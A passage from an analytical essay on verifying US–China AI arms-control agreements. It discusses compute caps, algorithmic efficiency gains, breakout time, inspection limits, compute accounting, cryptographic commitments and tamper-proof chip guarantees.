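| Slow breakout | Yes if a state must build new chips; no if it can divert existing ones | Weeks or months | No, if a hidden copy exists | No, once someone knows the method |

Of the inputs to AI, chips most resemble warheads. In the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. A limit would have to count computing power rather than chips, because a state allowed a fixed number of chips would replace old ones with better ones. It would also need a cutoff for which chips to count. The most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover many gamers' computers, require weaker gaming chips or leave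 those chips uncounted.

Limits on model weights are hard to verify. A state can demonstrate an AI capability, but it can't easily show that it has no hidden copy of a model. Limits on algorithms are even harder to verify because algorithms are ideas, which researchers carry in their heads and sometimes publish.

### A yield that grows every year

Algorithms keep becoming more efficient, so developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, can therefore grow even if physical compute doesn't. Warheads would have been similar if scientists had found a way to triple the yield of every existing one each year without modifying it. After two years, 1,550 warheads would have had the explosive power of 13,950 of the original ones, but the count under the treaty would still have been 1,550.

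If an agreement froze physical compute while efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would be 9 times larger after two years. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would be 36 times larger. To hold effective compute constant, the agreement would have to cut the permitted physical compute every year.

| Years after a freeze | Effective compute at 3 times a year | Effective compute at 6 times a year | Share of original chips that keeps it constant, at 3 times | The same, at 6 times |
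| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 11% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 3.7% | 0.5% |

Both rates come from published estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a central estimate of a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, the long first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after pretraining contribute a further factor of 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the overall rate at about a factor of 6 a year.

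Ho and colleagues first combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the compute used to train it, and *b* measures the quality of the training method. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

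The estimate is very uncertain because *k* rests on only three families of four models each. One family gives a rate of 4 times a year, another 5 and another 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. At those extremes, two years of frozen compute would leave effective compute unchanged or make it 2,500 times larger. For models with the best training methods at each date, the central estimate is higher, about 9 times a year. The true rate may also depend on the size of the training run, but the data are too sparse to test this.

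A freeze on compute would still slow AI down. On the same scale, leading models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that they would gain about 0.3 with compute held fixed. At that rate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 1.05 units, would take three and a half years, compared with about two at the recent pace. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, or smaller, if AI does more of the research.

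### Breakout time

Nuclear breakout time is roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon if it stopped complying. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen this from two or three months to at least a year, mainly by reducing Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. It also restricted research on better centrifuges. A centrifuge that enriched uranium several times faster would have shortened breakout time without increasing the number of machines.

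Better algorithms do the same to an AI agreement. Suppose a state follows the agreement and buys no more chips, but already has enough to train a dangerous system in 24 months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the training would take 8 months after one year of the agreement and less than 3 after two. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would take 4 months after one year and about 20 days after two.

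Harack and colleagues note that breakout time affects how often inspectors must visit. In this example, inspections every three months would be enough at first, since no state could finish the dangerous system between them. They would stop being enough after about 23 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one. After that, each government would have to worry that the other could finish before anyone noticed, and an agreement meant to calm the race would give each a reason to leave before the other did.

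Perry World House argues that people often overstate the problem of fast-changing technology. In its view, reducing risk depends on how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and they absorb it slowly enough for agreements to stay relevant for years. This argument works well for agreements on how armies use AI, such as rules on nuclear command. It works much less well for a cap on compute, because a better training method immediately changes what a laboratory can build under the cap, whether or not any army has used it.

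### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states could allow the necessary inspections. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Outsiders would have to look closely to tell civilian uses from military ones, but AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so looking closely would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

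Inspecting AI could expose more of a country's secrets than inspecting nuclear facilities does. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visits a power reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, an inspector might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner uses it. That information could reveal weak points in the host's defenses and the trade secrets of its leading companies. Vaynman and Volpe therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

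States have refused inspections for similar reasons before. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, partly because inspectors would have needed extensive access to the civilian biotechnology industry.

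AI may also move other weapons into the dead zone. A warship has cabins and life-support systems because it has a crew. A cargo ship that steers itself could carry missiles without any of these, and Vaynman and Volpe think its owner could make it look like any other freighter. They expect AI to cut the time it takes to convert some civilian systems to military use from months to hours.

### An AI cartel

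They propose keeping military AI recognizable instead of trying to limit AI itself, and cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space launchers looked much the same. The superpowers then put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them and kept space launchers above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. These choices weren't made for arms control, but they made the two types of rocket easy to tell apart.

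Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make such choices deliberately for AI, through a cartel of the leading states and companies. Its members might digitally watermark every military AI system, run these systems on separate hardware and networks, and require them to give reasons that people can follow. They would audit one another and sell military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinated exports of civilian nuclear technology and kept India out of the trade until 2008.

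Companies might join for money. Sellers of certified timber get higher prices, and American chemical firms faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments are large buyers of AI and could create similar incentives.

A state could cheat on the cartel by leaving the watermark out of its military software. A missile silo is hard to disguise, but unmarked military software looks just like civilian software, so auditors would still have to search the civilian sector. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe also limit the proposal to cases where any secret lead is short and brings only a limited advantage, and where being first to AGI doesn't let a state eliminate its adversaries. A race that meets those conditions is much less dangerous to begin with. The cartel could make ordinary military competition more transparent, but it wouldn't work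 in the case governments fear most, where the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries.

### Compute that is "spoken for"

Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, suggests that inspectors could account for compute instead of trying to tell civilian from military uses. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a country's chips can do a known maximum number in a year. Compute that the country can show it used for a particular purpose is "spoken for". The rest is "dark compute", and the aim is to make it too small to matter. Brundage thinks this is possible for the most advanced systems, though not for the many small ones.

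Inspectors would have to account for almost every chip, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country declares a million chips and inspectors confirm what 97 percent of them did all year. If a leading training run takes 100,000 chips for three months, it uses 25,000 chip-years, so the other 30,000 chips could complete a whole run in secret. If inspectors could not verify half a percent of the chips, those chips could do only a fifth of the run. But if algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year, that fifth will be enough for an equivalent run within 11 months, or within 18 months at 3 times a year. Inspectors would have to keep shrinking the unverified share, just as negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap on compute.

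The accounts also leave out undeclared chips. Brundage is fairly optimistic about this problem because so few firms make advanced chips, and their plants are too expensive to hide. But he expects China to make more of its own chips over time, which would mean tracking two supply chains instead of one. A country can also use chips in other countries. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese companies had flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to train models on computers there.

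### Proving compliance without showing the work

Inspectors would still need to know what the declared chips did, which the dead zone makes difficult. Harack, Brundage and colleagues describe a way to check computations without seeing them.

1. As a data center works, its equipment produces a short string of characters for each piece of code, data and model weights. The string, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing about the contents, but nobody can later substitute different contents without the mismatch showing.
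2. The country being inspected sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard.
3. The neutral computers check that the files match the commitments, then run tests on them. Each country can keep its own tests secret so that the other can't prepare for them.
4. Only the results leave the building, for example that a training run stayed under the limit.

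The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices on the cables between chips. Harack and colleagues think developers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, but they say nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the full network scheme would be. Adding new security features to the chips themselves would take several years, and neither country could easily rule out that the other had hidden something in them.

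One analysis concludes that states can't verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. This is encouraging because the analysis uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including fast algorithmic progress and training spread over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise says that several research problems need significant progress before states could check compliance with confidence. But Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing secrets.

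The scheme answers much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection to a cap on compute, because an inspector would no longer have to read a rival's code. But inspectors still couldn't use it to determine whether a permitted model will steer tractors or missiles. Five years may also be too long if Brundage's forecast for the end of 2027 is roughly right.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Another proposal is to have each chip enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a design called flexHEG. Every AI chip would come in a tamper-proof case with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor could report what the chip had done and stop it from breaking agreed rules, and it would disable the device if someone tried to open the case.

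The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in the processor, with some reason. Researchers have speculated that the U.S. National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor together and making both sides justify every choice. Alternatively, each device could carry one processor from each side and shut down if the two gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think commercial security chips are unlikely to be good enough, because firms rush them to market and buyers can't judge their security.

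Inspectors would watch the factories and thoroughly test a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheater slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would include at least one of them about 63 percent of the time, and with 3,000, about 95 percent of the time. A single altered device would almost certainly go undetected. Sampling can therefore protect a limit on compute much better than it can protect model weights, because secret training takes many chips, whereas Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

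Older chips without a guarantee processor are another gap. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, as Cunningham and colleagues report it has, chips made before the rule began would be under 3 percent of the total after three years. Under a freeze, they would remain almost all of it. If efficiency tripled each year, those old chips could do 27 times as much work after three years as they could at the start.

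Guarantees on chips could lengthen breakout time, which counting can't do. Suppose a chip works only while it holds a license that someone renews every few weeks. If a state's rival issues the licenses, the state loses the use of its chips when it leaves the agreement. Harack and colleagues compare this to the mutual vulnerability of nuclear deterrence, and concede that it looks like a weakness at first glance. Several countries could share the power to issue licenses instead. But if five sites each hold a key and every license needs all five, an attacker can stop new licenses for everyone by destroying one site, which makes each site a better target than any data center.

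FlexHEG is still a proposal. Engineers could build on existing open-source security designs, but the two governments would first have to agree on a standard, a body to oversee the factories and a register of chips. The project is plausible for the 2030s but would not help with a race that ends before then.

### What could an agreement hold steady?

A balance based on counting chips, as New START counted warheads, would not last. If both countries had the same number of chips, but one made its algorithms 6 times as efficient each year and the other 3 times, the first would have four times the effective compute after two years, and neither could be sure which was ahead. Both would then put more effort into algorithms, which the agreement wouldn't limit. The superpowers similarly competed after 1972 to make their missiles more accurate.

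Limiting how fast compute grows would demand less than capping the total, because nobody would have to decide how much AI is enough. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If the two countries agreed to let it grow by only a factor of 1.5 a year while efficiency grew by a factor of 6, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 a year instead of 24. They could revise the limit every year as estimates improved. But the limit would only slow the race, and each country would still want to move as fast as the rule allowed.

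Mutual knowledge of progress is the most achievable of the three. The two governments could exchange test results for their unreleased models. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their scale could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. It also raised an alarm about 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed, so an alarm would justify asking questions but not acting. Test results give only a lower bound on a rival's progress, because a government could withhold its best model. Compute accounting gives a rough upper bound, because a state with little dark compute can't have trained much in secret unless its algorithms are far better than anyone thinks.

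Knowing a rival's progress isn't enough for arms-race stability, because a government that sees its rival pulling ahead still feels pressure to build. But it gives each side a better chance of noticing a dangerous gap while the gap is still small. Combined with a limit on compute growth, it could give both governments more time to respond, which is probably the most an agreement could achieve until inspectors have better tools.
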